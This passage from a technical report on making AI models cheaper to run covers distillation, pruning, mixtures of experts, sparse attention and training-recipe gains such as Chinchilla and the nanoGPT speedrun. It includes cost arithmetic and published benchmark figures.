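The DeepSeek result might suggest that distillation is always the better way to make a small model. Apple's study tested this for ordinary text prediction, with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens of training text. Busbridge and his co-authors measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. They found that the student's loss follows a formula:

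student's loss = teacher's loss + k × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

Here N is the student's parameter count and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The experiments determine the constants A, B, α, β and γ. The factor k depends on how good the teacher is compared with how good the student could have become alone. The formula fits the measurements to within about 1%.

A better teacher lowers the first term but raises k, because its predictions are harder for a small model to imitate. Past some point, the rise in k outweighs the drop in the first term, and a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. It limits the useful ratio of teacher size to student size, because a small student of fixed size stops benefiting long before the teacher stops improving. In these experiments, the teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's loss.

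Given enough data or computation, ordinary training always produces a small model as good as a distilled one. Below a threshold that rises with the student's size, distillation gives a better student for the same computation, but only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. If a developer has to train a teacher just to make one student, using all the computation to train the small model directly gives a better result.

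These findings are consistent with DeepSeek's because the two compared distillation with different alternatives. Apple compared it with direct training on plentiful human text, where a small model can learn from every token, whereas DeepSeek's alternative was reinforcement learning, which requires a small model to produce its own good examples.

### The whole cost

Busbridge and colleagues add up the computation in three parts: training the student, running the teacher to get its probabilities, and training the teacher. With the approximations used earlier for training and inference, the total is

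6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T,

where S stands for the student and T for the teacher. Take a teacher with 100 billion parameters that trained on 2 trillion tokens, and a student a hundredth of its size that trains on 1 trillion. Training the student takes 6 × 10²¹ operations. Getting the teacher's probabilities takes 2 × 10²³, or 33 times as much, and training the teacher took 1.2 × 10²⁴. The student's own training is less than half a percent of the total.

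The developer can store the teacher's probabilities and reuse them for other students. If many people use the student, the computation it saves soon matches the computation used for distillation. Each token the student generates in place of the teacher saves about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, so the savings match everything except the teacher's training after about a trillion tokens. At the 19 trillion tokens a day that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's chips in 2025, this would take less than two hours.

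A shorter distillation into an already trained model takes far less computation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. One pass through them takes a 32-billion-parameter student about 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Epoch AI estimates that training the teacher took 4 × 10²⁴, about 5,000 times as many. If each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, 64 chips could finish the distillation in about eight hours. However, the student's makers had already trained it on trillions of tokens, and each trillion took about 250 times as much computation as the distillation.

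The large model therefore has to come first, but small ones can follow within days. A developer who wanted only one student would have no reason to train a teacher a hundred times larger than necessary. When Apple researchers looked for the best way to split a single budget between the two, the ideal teacher was only slightly larger than the student. A teacher is far larger than its student when somebody wanted the large model for its own sake and the distillation is a by-product, which is the situation Gwern had in mind.

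In principle, developers could train the small model directly. *Neural Net Sparsity*, a page on Gwern's site, says that small networks typically can't reach the same performance that way, and that researchers often explain this by saying that large networks have an easier path to a good solution. In Apple's results, though, small models did catch up when they had enough data. Even so, until a large model has reached a given level of skill, developers may not know that the level is possible or that a small model is worth the effort.

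### Can a student be a hundredth of the size?

*Neural Net Sparsity* makes a broader version of the hundredfold claim, arguing that once any network reaches some goal, a much more efficient one is likely to follow, "potentially orders of magnitude smaller or faster". The page lists successes in several kinds of compression, with savings of up to about 17,000% (presumably a factor of 170). Because it is a list of successes, it shows that such ratios occur but not how often.

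Large reductions in size are easiest when the model's goal is narrow. In the discussion *Is there a compute efficient algorithm for agency*, one participant says that engineers routinely shrink image classifiers to 10%, 1% or less of their size to run them on phones. Another accepts that large networks contain a lot of waste but believes that removing some of it makes them less robust, meaning they cope worse with unusual inputs. Neither gives measurements. A loss of robustness would be easy to miss, because standard test sets contain few unusual inputs.

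For general-purpose models, the evidence suggests a much smaller ratio. Epoch AI notes that the apparent savings from distilling DeepSeek-R1 vary suspiciously between tests, from several times less training computation on GPQA Diamond to orders of magnitude less on MATH. It also looked at how OpenAI's "mini" models do across many tests. Judging by their speed, these may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, but everyday questions may not reveal the difference, and the mini models often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation makes models several times more efficient, and it would be "pretty surprised" if a student a hundred times smaller had the same broad abilities.

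Distillation preserves reasoning better than factual knowledge because facts are harder to compress. A method for solving equations is short and works for any number of problems, so a small model can store it. The birthplaces of a million people follow no common rule, so a model has to store each one separately. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters has only 3 gigabytes to hold everything it has learned. A student model can look up some missing facts with a search tool, but it still needs enough stored knowledge to identify what is missing.

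The hard tasks also limit the number of extra copies. Suppose a student needs a hundredth of the teacher's computation and can handle 80% of the work, with the teacher doing the rest. Total computation falls to 0.2 + 0.8/100, or about 21% of the original, so the same chips can do 4.8 times as much work. If the student needed a 25th of the teacher's computation, the factor would be 4.3. Beyond that point, training the student to handle more of the work helps more than making it smaller.

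By 2026, distillation had become routine for very large models. Multiverse Computing's *Making Knowledge Distillation Cheap Enough to Run at Scale* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs about 3 terabytes of memory just to load. The company says it can now distil models on 32,000-token texts with one GPU instead of four servers. It sells compressed models, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. If the claim is right, the saving makes student models easier to produce but doesn't improve them.

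### Copying through public interfaces

Training on teacher-written text requires only the text, so a company can distil a competitor's model without having its parameters. It sends the model many questions through the public interface and trains its own model on the answers. Accusations of this kind date back to at least 2023, when Heath published "ByteDance Is Secretly Using OpenAI's Tech to Build a Competitor", an article listed in Gwern's directory.

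According to Epoch AI, Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling from the outputs of its model Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it takes to distil DeepSeek-R1. At, say, $10 per million tokens, these would cost $1 million. Nathan Lambert, a researcher quoted by Epoch AI, thought that much data could "meaningfully improve" the later stages of a model's training. A competitor's accusation doesn't establish how much the companies copied or how much it helped them, but these figures make it plausible that copying is cheap.

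Distillation matters for a hardware overhang because it lets companies use another company's training run to get more capability from their own chips. A competitor that could not afford to train the teacher model can still run something close to it on existing hardware. Epoch AI guesses that for laboratories with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, distillation narrows the gap several-fold without closing it. These laboratories would still have to do their own large-scale reinforcement learning, since imitation alone probably doesn't produce reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

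The leading laboratories can also slow the copying by restricting their strongest models to internal use or selected customers. They could still distill those models for their own use, so the extra copies would run mainly on their own chips.

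## How much computation can be skipped by making models sparse?

Developers can make a large model sparse, so that it skips part of its arithmetic, instead of distilling it into a smaller one. Pruning deletes parameters permanently. A mixture of experts keeps all its parameters but uses only some of them for each token. Sparse attention limits how much of the earlier text the model uses to process each token. A model can combine all three, because pruning and mixtures of experts reduce the arithmetic done with parameters, while sparse attention reduces the arithmetic that grows with the length of the text.

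### Pruning

Each parameter in a neural network multiplies an input, so a parameter close to zero usually has little effect on the result. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest parameters to zero, trains the rest to recover lost accuracy, and repeats. In 2015, Song Han and colleagues used it to cut AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million without losing accuracy.

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin asked whether the small network that survives pruning could have learned the task by itself. They recorded a network's random starting values, then trained and pruned it. They then reset the surviving parameters to their starting values and trained only those. On small image tasks, networks with 10–20% of their parameters left often matched the original's accuracy. With new random starting values, they did worse. Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which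 holds that a large random network contains a small one that happens to start with good values. *Neural Net Sparsity* likewise describes many small networks as "in some sense already present" in the large one. But Frankle and Carbin's procedure finds the small network only by training the large one first, so it reduces the computation needed to run a model but not to train it.

Repeatedly retraining a large language model takes a lot of computation, so researchers developed one-shot methods that prune a trained model in hours. SparseGPT prunes one layer at a time, adjusting the remaining parameters so that the layer's output on sample text changes as little as possible. Wanda leaves the remaining parameters unchanged. It scores each parameter by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, which measures importance better than the parameter's size alone. For example, Wanda keeps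 a parameter of 0.1 with inputs around 20 (a score of 2) over a parameter of 0.5 with inputs around 1 (a score of 0.5).

According to *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026), an early method called SparseGPT removed 50–60% of the parameters from two models with about 175 billion each, with little increase in perplexity. Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next token, and a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Wanda, another early method, removed half the parameters from a 65-billion-parameter Llama model, which still did as well as the original on a set of standard tasks.

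Newer tests show where this stops working. *QK-Wanda* (2026) reports that raising Wanda's sparsity from 30% to 50% lowered average accuracy on seven tasks by 1.5 to 3.7 percentage points across three models. At 80%, the models were useless, and two had a perplexity above 1,000. Deeper cuts seem to need the retraining that one-shot methods avoid. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes a comparison in which one-shot pruning was better for small cuts and repeated pruning for large ones. With a fixed amount of retraining, the two were about equal near 80%.

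### Why removing 90% of the parameters doesn't make a model ten times faster

GPUs multiply matrices in rectangular blocks, loading and processing all the numbers in a block together. A program can skip a block only if every number in it is zero. If 90% of the parameters are zero and the zeros are scattered at random, a 4 × 4 block has about a 19% chance of being all zeros, and a 16 × 16 block has a chance of about two in a trillion. The chip therefore does nearly all of the original work, most of it multiplying by zero. This is an example of the "hardware lottery", in which methods succeed partly because they suit the available chips.

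A program can instead store only the surviving parameters, but it also has to record where they belong. If it marks each original position with one bit, a 16-bit model with 10% of its parameters left needs 1.6 + 1 = 2.6 bits per original parameter, so memory use falls by a factor of about six instead of ten. Finding the matching input for each parameter also takes time. Some of the model's work doesn't involve the pruned matrices. If those matrices account for 80% of the running time and become ten times faster, the whole model becomes only 3.6 times faster.

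Structured pruning avoids the problem by removing whole units, which leaves a smaller dense matrix that any chip can process efficiently, but it damages the model more. In *GPrune-LLM* (2026), a version of Wanda that removes whole units produced a perplexity of 206 when it kept half of the model and 1,944 when it kept 30%. FANG, a better method, produced 26 and 75 at the same sizes.

### Nvidia's 2-in-4 pattern

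Since 2020, Nvidia's GPUs have supported a compromise in which at most two parameters in each group of four consecutive ones can be non-zero. The chip stores those two, each with a two-bit number giving its position in the group. It uses these positions to select the two matching inputs and skips the other two.

Suppose the parameters are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7, and the inputs are 2, 3, 5 and 1. The full sum is 1.8 − 0.3 + 0.25 − 0.7 = 1.05. With only the two parameters largest in magnitude, the sum is 1.8 − 0.7 = 1.1, and the chip does half as many multiplications, so the nominal speed-up is a factor of two. Memory shrinks by less. Four 16-bit parameters go from 64 bits to 36, and four 4-bit parameters go from 16 bits to 12.

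*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) measured the speed-up on three types of GPU, for the matrix multiplications alone and for a whole 8-billion-parameter Llama model. *SparseForge* (2026) tested an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and *Mind the Approximation* (2026) tested a model that processes images. The table gives the speed of the sparse version relative to the dense one.

| Test | Chip | Relative speed |
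|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplications, 8-bit (Qin) | L40S | 1.65 |
| Matrix multiplications, 8-bit (Qin) | H100 | 1.42 |
| Matrix multiplications, 8-bit (Qin) | RTX PRO 6000 | 1.33 |
| Whole model reading prompts, 8-bit (Qin) | H100 | 1.27 |
| Whole model writing for 64 users, 8-bit (Qin) | H100 | 1.16 |
| Whole model writing for one user, 16-bit (Qin) | H100 | 0.85 |
| Whole model (*SparseForge*) | H800 | 1.41–1.44 |
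| Image model (*Mind the Approximation*) | A100 | 0.8 |
| Image model (*Mind the Approximation*) | H100 | 0.5 |

None of the tests came close to a twofold speedup, and in three of them the sparse version was slower. The image model probably did badly because its matrices are smaller than the ones the sparse software is tuned for. Software may also explain why *SparseForge* found a much larger gain than Qin on a similar chip, since *SparseForge* used Nvidia's own program for running models and Qin used vLLM, an open-source one.

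The pattern also reduces accuracy, because the pruning method must delete two parameters from every group even when three of them matter. In *SpenseGPT* (2026), pruning part of a 36-billion-parameter model in this way lowered its average score on difficult tests from 73.9 to 65.2. Qin tested the Llama model on 250 school-level maths problems. The dense 8-bit model solved 55% of them, and one-shot pruning cut this to 3%. A pruned version that other developers had retrained on 13 billion tokens solved 63%, although with so few problems its lead over the dense model may be chance. Qin's own version, retrained on 1 billion tokens, solved only 31%. The two retrained versions had almost the same perplexity (8.19 and 8.25), so checking perplexity alone would have missed the difference.

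Developers usually gain more from quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits, than from sparsity. In Qin's measurements, going from 16 bits to 8 was both faster and more accurate than staying at 16 and adding the 2-in-4 pattern. Pruning is less accurate because it discards half the parameters, whereas rounding changes each one only slightly. For normally distributed parameters, the pattern causes an error of about 36%, compared with 0.6% for rounding to 8 bits. The pattern is therefore worth adding only once a model already uses the lowest precision its chip supports. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips that is 4 bits, where the hardware requires a stricter pattern that keeps or drops parameters in adjacent pairs. A model pruned this way ran 1.4 times faster, but after retraining on 1 billion tokens it solved 13% of the maths problems, while the dense 4-bit version solved 46%.

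Few people use the feature. In 2026, the maintainers of vLLM removed their support for it for that reason.

### How a mixture of experts works

Each layer of a language model has an attention step, in which a token draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward step with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 does this in three steps:

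1. The router compares the token's internal representation, a list of numbers, with a similar list for each expert. This gives each expert a score between 0 and 1.
2. It selects a fixed number of experts with the highest scores.
3. The selected experts process the token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighting each by its share of the selected scores, and includes the output of a shared expert that processes every token.

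If four experts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 and the router selects two, their weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

During training, a few experts can receive most of the tokens. They learn more, so the router sends them even more tokens, while the rest learn almost nothing. The chips that hold the busy experts also become overloaded while other chips wait. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for uneven loads, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a bias, an adjustable number that the router adds to each expert's score. After every training step, the program slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. With a bias of −0.5, the second expert in the example would drop to 0.1, and the router would select the third instead. The biases affect only the selection, and the weights still come from the original scores.

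A model's active parameters, the ones it uses for a given token, can be far fewer than its total parameters. The table compares DeepSeek-V3 with newer open models from the same company, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026).

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
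| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, writing | 552 billion | 16 billion | 2.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reading | 552 billion | 8 billion | 1.4% |

(The total for V4.1-Flash leaves out 196 billion parameters in a separate component called Engram.)

DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about 98 billion operations per token, while a dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need 3.2 trillion, or 33 times as many. This ratio overstates the gain from sparsity, because the dense model would probably be better. A fairer test would compare the quality of the models each design produces with the same amount of computation.

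### Scaling laws for sparsity

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 79 billion in total, then fitted a formula to the models' losses. For a fixed number of training operations, the predicted loss kept falling as the models became sparser, up to the formula's limit of 98.5% of parameters inactive for each token. By that measure, developers should make their models as sparse as they can.

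But operations take longer in sparser models. The researchers, who work at Amazon, estimated that on 512 GPUs the sparsest design would take 1.7 times as long per operation as the least sparse one. Dividing the experts into smaller pieces also lowered the predicted loss, but it made each operation take up to 2.66 times as long. When they instead fixed the hardware at 32 GPUs and the time at five days, a less sparse design came out best. In that time, designs more than 96% sparse couldn't complete the amount of training that was best under the other calculation.

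The extra time reduces the gain but doesn't necessarily cancel it. If a sparser model reaches the same loss with half the operations, and each operation takes 1.7 times as long, training still finishes 15% sooner.

Earlier work also found diminishing returns. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) cites a 2022 finding that extra sparsity helps much less beyond 256 experts. The scores of the Switch Transformer teachers described earlier also improved less with each increase in size. The best sparsity also depends on what the developer holds fixed. According to Sarkar and colleagues, *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) found that for a given total number of parameters, a larger training budget favours a less sparse model.

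### Does the saving survive in practice?

A mixture of experts cuts the arithmetic for training and inference by the same proportion. Memory and communication overheads offset some of this saving, and researchers disagree about how much.

Every expert has to be in memory, because the model might use any of them for the next token. At 4 bits per parameter, the precision DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses for most of its experts, 1.6 trillion parameters take up about 800 gigabytes. A dense model with 49 billion parameters would need about 25 gigabytes. The extra memory makes DeepSeek-V4-Pro impractical for someone with a single GPU, but it matters less to a company with thousands, since many copies can share one set of parameters. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) argues that a mixture of experts can beat a dense model even when both have the same amount of memory. This is possible because a model with fewer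 active parameters can train on more text with the same computation.

Batching is a bigger problem for anyone running the model. In each layer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 6 of its 384 routed experts per token, or one in 64. For a single request, the chips read only those six and the shared expert. But if 64 requests run together and their choices are independent and evenly spread, they use about 63% of the routed experts between them. The chips then read roughly 20 times as much data as they would for a dense model with 49 billion parameters, while doing about the same amount of arithmetic.

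A model like V4-Pro would need a batch of about 9,000 requests to give each expert 140 tokens, the batch size that a V100 needed in the GPT-3 example. That is easy in training, where DeepSeek used batches of up to 94 million tokens. It may also be feasible for a very popular service, but a smaller operator would lose much of the saving.

Communication can also reduce the gain, because operators spread the experts over many chips. Each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to travel back. *DeepSeek-V4* argues that this need not slow the model down, because the transfers take less time than the arithmetic, so a program can process one group of experts while it moves data for the next. The paper calculates that V4-Pro needs one gigabyte per second of bandwidth between chips for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip doing 1,000 trillion operations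 per second would therefore need about 160 gigabytes per second. Connections within a server are usually faster than that, but connections between servers often aren't. Overlapping the transfers with the arithmetic made the experts run 1.5 to 1.73 times faster in general use.

This suggests that better software could remove some of the delay that Sarkar and colleagues estimated. Some of it would remain because small experts also give each chip small matrices, which GPUs process inefficiently. Mixtures of experts save computation in both training and inference, but most of the benefit goes to those who train and run models at large scale.

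### Sparse attention

In full attention, a model compares each token with every token before it. A text of n tokens needs about n²/2 comparisons, and doubling the length quadruples that number. If each token attends to only k earlier ones, the total is about n × k. For a text of 131,072 tokens and k = 2,048, this reduces the comparisons by a factor of 32 over the whole text and 64 for the last token.

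*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a small component, the "lightning indexer", that chooses those k tokens by giving every earlier token a rough relevance score. The main attention step then processes only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. The indexer still has to score every pair of tokens, so its work grows with n². *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives its computation as proportional to n² × d × h, where d is the length of the lists of numbers it compares and h is the number of comparisons it makes for each pair. Because d and h are small and the indexer can use 8-bit arithmetic, it takes much less computation than full attention. For very long texts, though, it eventually becomes the largest part of the computation.

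DeepSeek added sparse attention to an already trained model. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the existing attention, and then trained the whole model on another 944 billion. The two stages together used about 6% as many tokens as the 14.8 trillion used for DeepSeek-V3, so existing models can gain from sparse attention without being retrained from scratch.

The company found no substantial loss of quality compared with the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and people who compared answers from the two models rated them about equally. In an independent test of reasoning over long texts, an experimental version with the new attention scored four points higher. The model could still fail on tasks that depend on small details in many parts of a text, where 2,048 tokens may be too few.

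The savings were large for long texts. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* reports that at 32,000 tokens of context, DeepSeek's estimated cost fell from about $0.60 to $0.10 per million tokens. DeepSeek announced price cuts of more than 50%, and The Decoder's *Deepseek slashes API prices by up to 75 percent* lists cuts of 50% for new input and 75% for output. The cost estimates are better evidence of the savings than the prices, which also depend on competition, but both come from the company. The savings are much smaller for short texts, because attention accounts for little of their cost.

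This kind of sparse attention doesn't shrink the key-value cache, because the model may still select any earlier token. DeepSeek-V4 therefore also compresses the cache. In about half the layers, it combines every 4 tokens into one entry and selects the most relevant entries. In the others, it combines every 128 tokens and attends to all the resulting entries, about 8,000 for a text of a million tokens. At that length, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as DeepSeek-V3.2 and a cache one-tenth the size. For running many copies, the smaller cache may matter more than the saved operations, because the same spare memory can hold about ten times as many long texts. It also makes it easier to reach the large batches that a mixture of experts needs.

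### How much is left to gain?

Leading open models already get most of the possible gain from mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leaves 97% of its parameters inactive for each token. If it activated only 1.5% of them, the limit of Amazon's formula, it would do about half as much arithmetic, but it would probably be a worse model, and each operation would take longer. The 2-in-4 pattern might make it another 1.2 or 1.3 times faster, if retraining could restore its accuracy. For models like this, further sparsity of the kinds tested so far would probably save a factor of two or three, far less than the tenfold or hundredfold savings one might expect from the raw parameter counts.

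The computation needed to process long texts may have more room to fall, since DeepSeek cut it sharply twice in about a year. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares cached entries between layers and makes later indexers search only the tokens that an earlier indexer shortlisted.

It is harder to tell how much the leading closed models could still gain, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the parameter counts of their best models. But Google has said that its Gemini 2.5 models are mixtures of experts. DeepSeek has also published its methods in detail, and companies that spend billions of dollars a year on computing have strong reasons to copy anything that works.

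## How much is gained by correcting a model's architecture and training recipe?

Besides using mixtures of experts, developers of language models have changed the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, the parameters' starting values, the balance between model size and data, and the way a model stores what it has read. Researchers compare such changes by algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which a new recipe reduces the compute needed for equal performance. If an old recipe needs 8 × 10²⁰ operations to reach a given level of performance and a new one needs 2 × 10²⁰, the gain is a factor of four.

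To measure the gain, researchers train models of several sizes with each recipe and plot their loss against the compute used. They subtract the loss that no model could avoid, since text isn't perfectly predictable, and use logarithmic scales for both axes. Each recipe then gives roughly a straight line sloping downward, and the horizontal distance between the lines gives the gain at a given loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses this gain as a function f(C), where the new recipe needs C/f(C) compute to match the old recipe's loss at compute C.

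On a log-log plot of avoidable loss against compute, a small vertical gap between two recipes' lines corresponds to a large difference in compute. In one set of experiments with transformers, the attention-based design behind nearly all current language models, the avoidable loss was proportional to C^−0.093, where C is compute, so doubling the compute lowered the loss by only about 6%. A recipe that lowers it by 6% at the same compute is therefore equivalent to doubling the compute. If the lines are parallel, the gain is the same at every scale. If the new recipe's line is steeper, the gain grows with compute, so no single number describes it.

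### The nanoGPT speedrun

The public contest *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) provides an unusually well-controlled case. Entrants have eight H100 GPUs and must train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text as fast as they can. Andrej Karpathy reached that loss in 45 minutes when he reproduced the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Entrants can change almost anything except the stream of training text.

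By March 2026 the record was down to about 86 seconds, 31 times faster than Karpathy's run. BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results* reports a later human record of 79.7 seconds and a claim of 77.5 by the company Recursive, whose automated system searched for improvements. These are the largest single steps in the first year of the contest:

| Change | Minutes before | Minutes after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
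| Better learning rate and encoding of word positions | 45 | 31.4 | 1.43× |
| Muon optimiser | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26× |
| New starting values, normalised attention, new activation function | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47× |
| Shortcuts between layers, limits on output scores | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32× |
| FlexAttention | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43× |

An optimiser is the rule that turns the errors found in each batch of text into changes to the parameters. The changes to one matrix of parameters can be very uneven, large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. The Muon optimiser evens them out by applying the formula 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵ five times in a row to the size s of the change in each direction. A direction of size 0.1 ends up at about 0.71 and one of size 0.9 at about 0.68, so a ninefold difference almost disappears. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which GPUs do quickly, and adds less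 than 2% to the running time. Two later records improved Muon and divided its work among the GPUs, bringing its total contribution to about 1.6×.

The new starting values set the last matrix in each block of the network to zero, so each block at first passes its input on unchanged and only gradually begins to contribute. Normalising attention keeps its scores from growing too large. METR describes the FlexAttention record as essentially a matter of switching to that library, which computes attention efficiently for whatever pattern of tokens the programmer chooses.

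Changes in data handling saved less. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for a period in 2025. Starting each training sequence at the beginning of a document saved about 3 seconds, and loading the next batch while the GPUs were busy saved 1.5 seconds. Widening the attention window during training saved 4 seconds.

Most of the speed-up came from learning more per token. By early 2025, training time had fallen 15-fold, to three minutes, and training text had fallen 14-fold, from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, so the GPUs processed text at almost the same rate as before. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that doing the same arithmetic faster contributed only a factor of about 1.1 over the whole contest, though Karpathy's code was already efficient.

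Much of the gain also came from existing research. METR (2026) classified 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of earlier work 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6. These factors multiply to roughly the full 31× speed-up. A well-read programmer could therefore have achieved much of it without discovering anything, so 31× greatly overstates what the contest added to the field's knowledge.

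Further gains are still fairly cheap. METR (2026) interviewed two regular contributors and estimated that each further 1% cut in training time takes about 16 hours of work, or very roughly $2,500. Halving the time again would take about 70 such cuts, or $170,000 of labour, if they didn't become harder to find.

### Do the savings survive at larger scale?

Much of the speedrun recipe's gain carried over to a model twelve times larger. In October 2024 Jordan applied the recipe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which matched the largest GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. That is a gain of 2.5×, while the gain for the 124-million-parameter model at that point was about 3.5×. A trick that helps the small model might still do nothing for one a thousand times larger.

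The contest also has a track for a model of about 350 million parameters, with a lower target loss. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, scaling up the small model's recipe in January 2025 cut the larger model's training time from 5.8 hours to 29 minutes in one step. That is a 12-fold speedup, compared with the 15-fold speedup the small track had reached by then.

Muon was also used to train two much larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Jordan doubts that some of the other tricks will scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the limits on output scores. Settings tuned for a two-minute run may also be wrong for a two-month run. The speedrun is good evidence that simple, general improvements carry over to larger models, but frontier models are unlikely to gain the full factor of 31.

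### Chinchilla and the size of the dataset

Developers wasted more compute by making their models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. In a 2020 study, OpenAI had advised spending most of any extra compute on more parameters and relatively little on more text. OpenAI accordingly trained GPT-3 on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and DeepMind trained Gopher on about one.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) showed that this was wrong. Its researchers, also at DeepMind, predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times as much text, would make better use of the same compute. They then trained one, called Chinchilla. They described a model's loss as

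loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and E is the unavoidable loss. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. With their fitted constants (A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28), the comparison is:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
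| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Training operations (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Loss from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Total avoidable loss | 0.303 | 0.247 |

Gopher had so little training data for its size that making it larger could hardly have helped. Chinchilla lost a little by being smaller but gained much more from training on more text. *EfficientLLM* (2025) reports that Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which is more than seven points above Gopher's score.

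By the same formula, a model with 35 billion parameters and 700 billion training tokens would have about the same loss as Gopher but need only 1.5 × 10²³ training operations, about 3.4 times fewer. It would also need an eighth of the arithmetic to write each token, so the same chips could run many more copies. Other researchers have since questioned the formula's exact constants, but the main finding has held up. DeepMind needed over a trillion tokens of text and a complete new training run for this gain, but no new kind of chip or network. Because it required retraining, the method could not have quickly improved Gopher itself.

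The 2020 advice was wrong because of how the researchers had measured. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says they extrapolated from the early stages of training instead of from finished runs, which biased the results towards large models trained briefly. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that also attributes the error to the small size of the test models and to how the researchers counted parameters.

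Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed training budget, but a developer that expects many users will often train a smaller model for longer, because the extra training costs less than running a larger model for all of them. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 200 per parameter.

### Attention with a smaller cache

Some corrections save little or no training compute but let the same chips run more copies of a model. The most important ones shrink the key-value cache, which stores what the model has computed about earlier text.

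Each attention layer contains many heads, which process the earlier text in parallel, each picking out different information. In the original transformer, every head has its own query (a description of the information needed), key (what the query is compared with at each earlier token) and value (the information passed on from that token). GPT-3 has 96 heads per layer, so each layer stores 96 keys and 96 values for each token. In grouped-query attention, several heads share a key and a value but keep separate queries.

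If GPT-3's attention heads shared keys and values in groups of eight, it would store 12 keys and 12 values per layer for each token. Its cache would shrink from 4.7 megabytes per token to 0.6, and a full-length text of 2,048 tokens would take up 1.2 gigabytes instead of 9.7. The 22 V100s in the earlier example had room for 36 such texts but needed about 140 to keep their arithmetic units busy. With grouped queries, they would have room for about 290.

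Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek developed, compresses the cache instead of sharing parts of it. For each token, a layer stores one short list of numbers, and the model uses learned matrices to recover the keys and values of all the layer's heads from that list. DeepSeek-V3 stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, including a small separate key for the token's position. Storing full keys and values for the layer's 128 heads would take 32,768 numbers, 57 times as many. The model does more arithmetic for each number it reads from memory, but chips usually have spare arithmetic capacity when generating text.

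Sharing keys and values can make a model slightly worse, since the heads have less freedom to look for different things. But it is easier to add to an existing model than Chinchilla's correction was. In 2023 Google researchers converted trained models to grouped queries using about 5% of the original training compute. Measures of training efficiency miss this important source of extra copies.

### Estimates of overall progress

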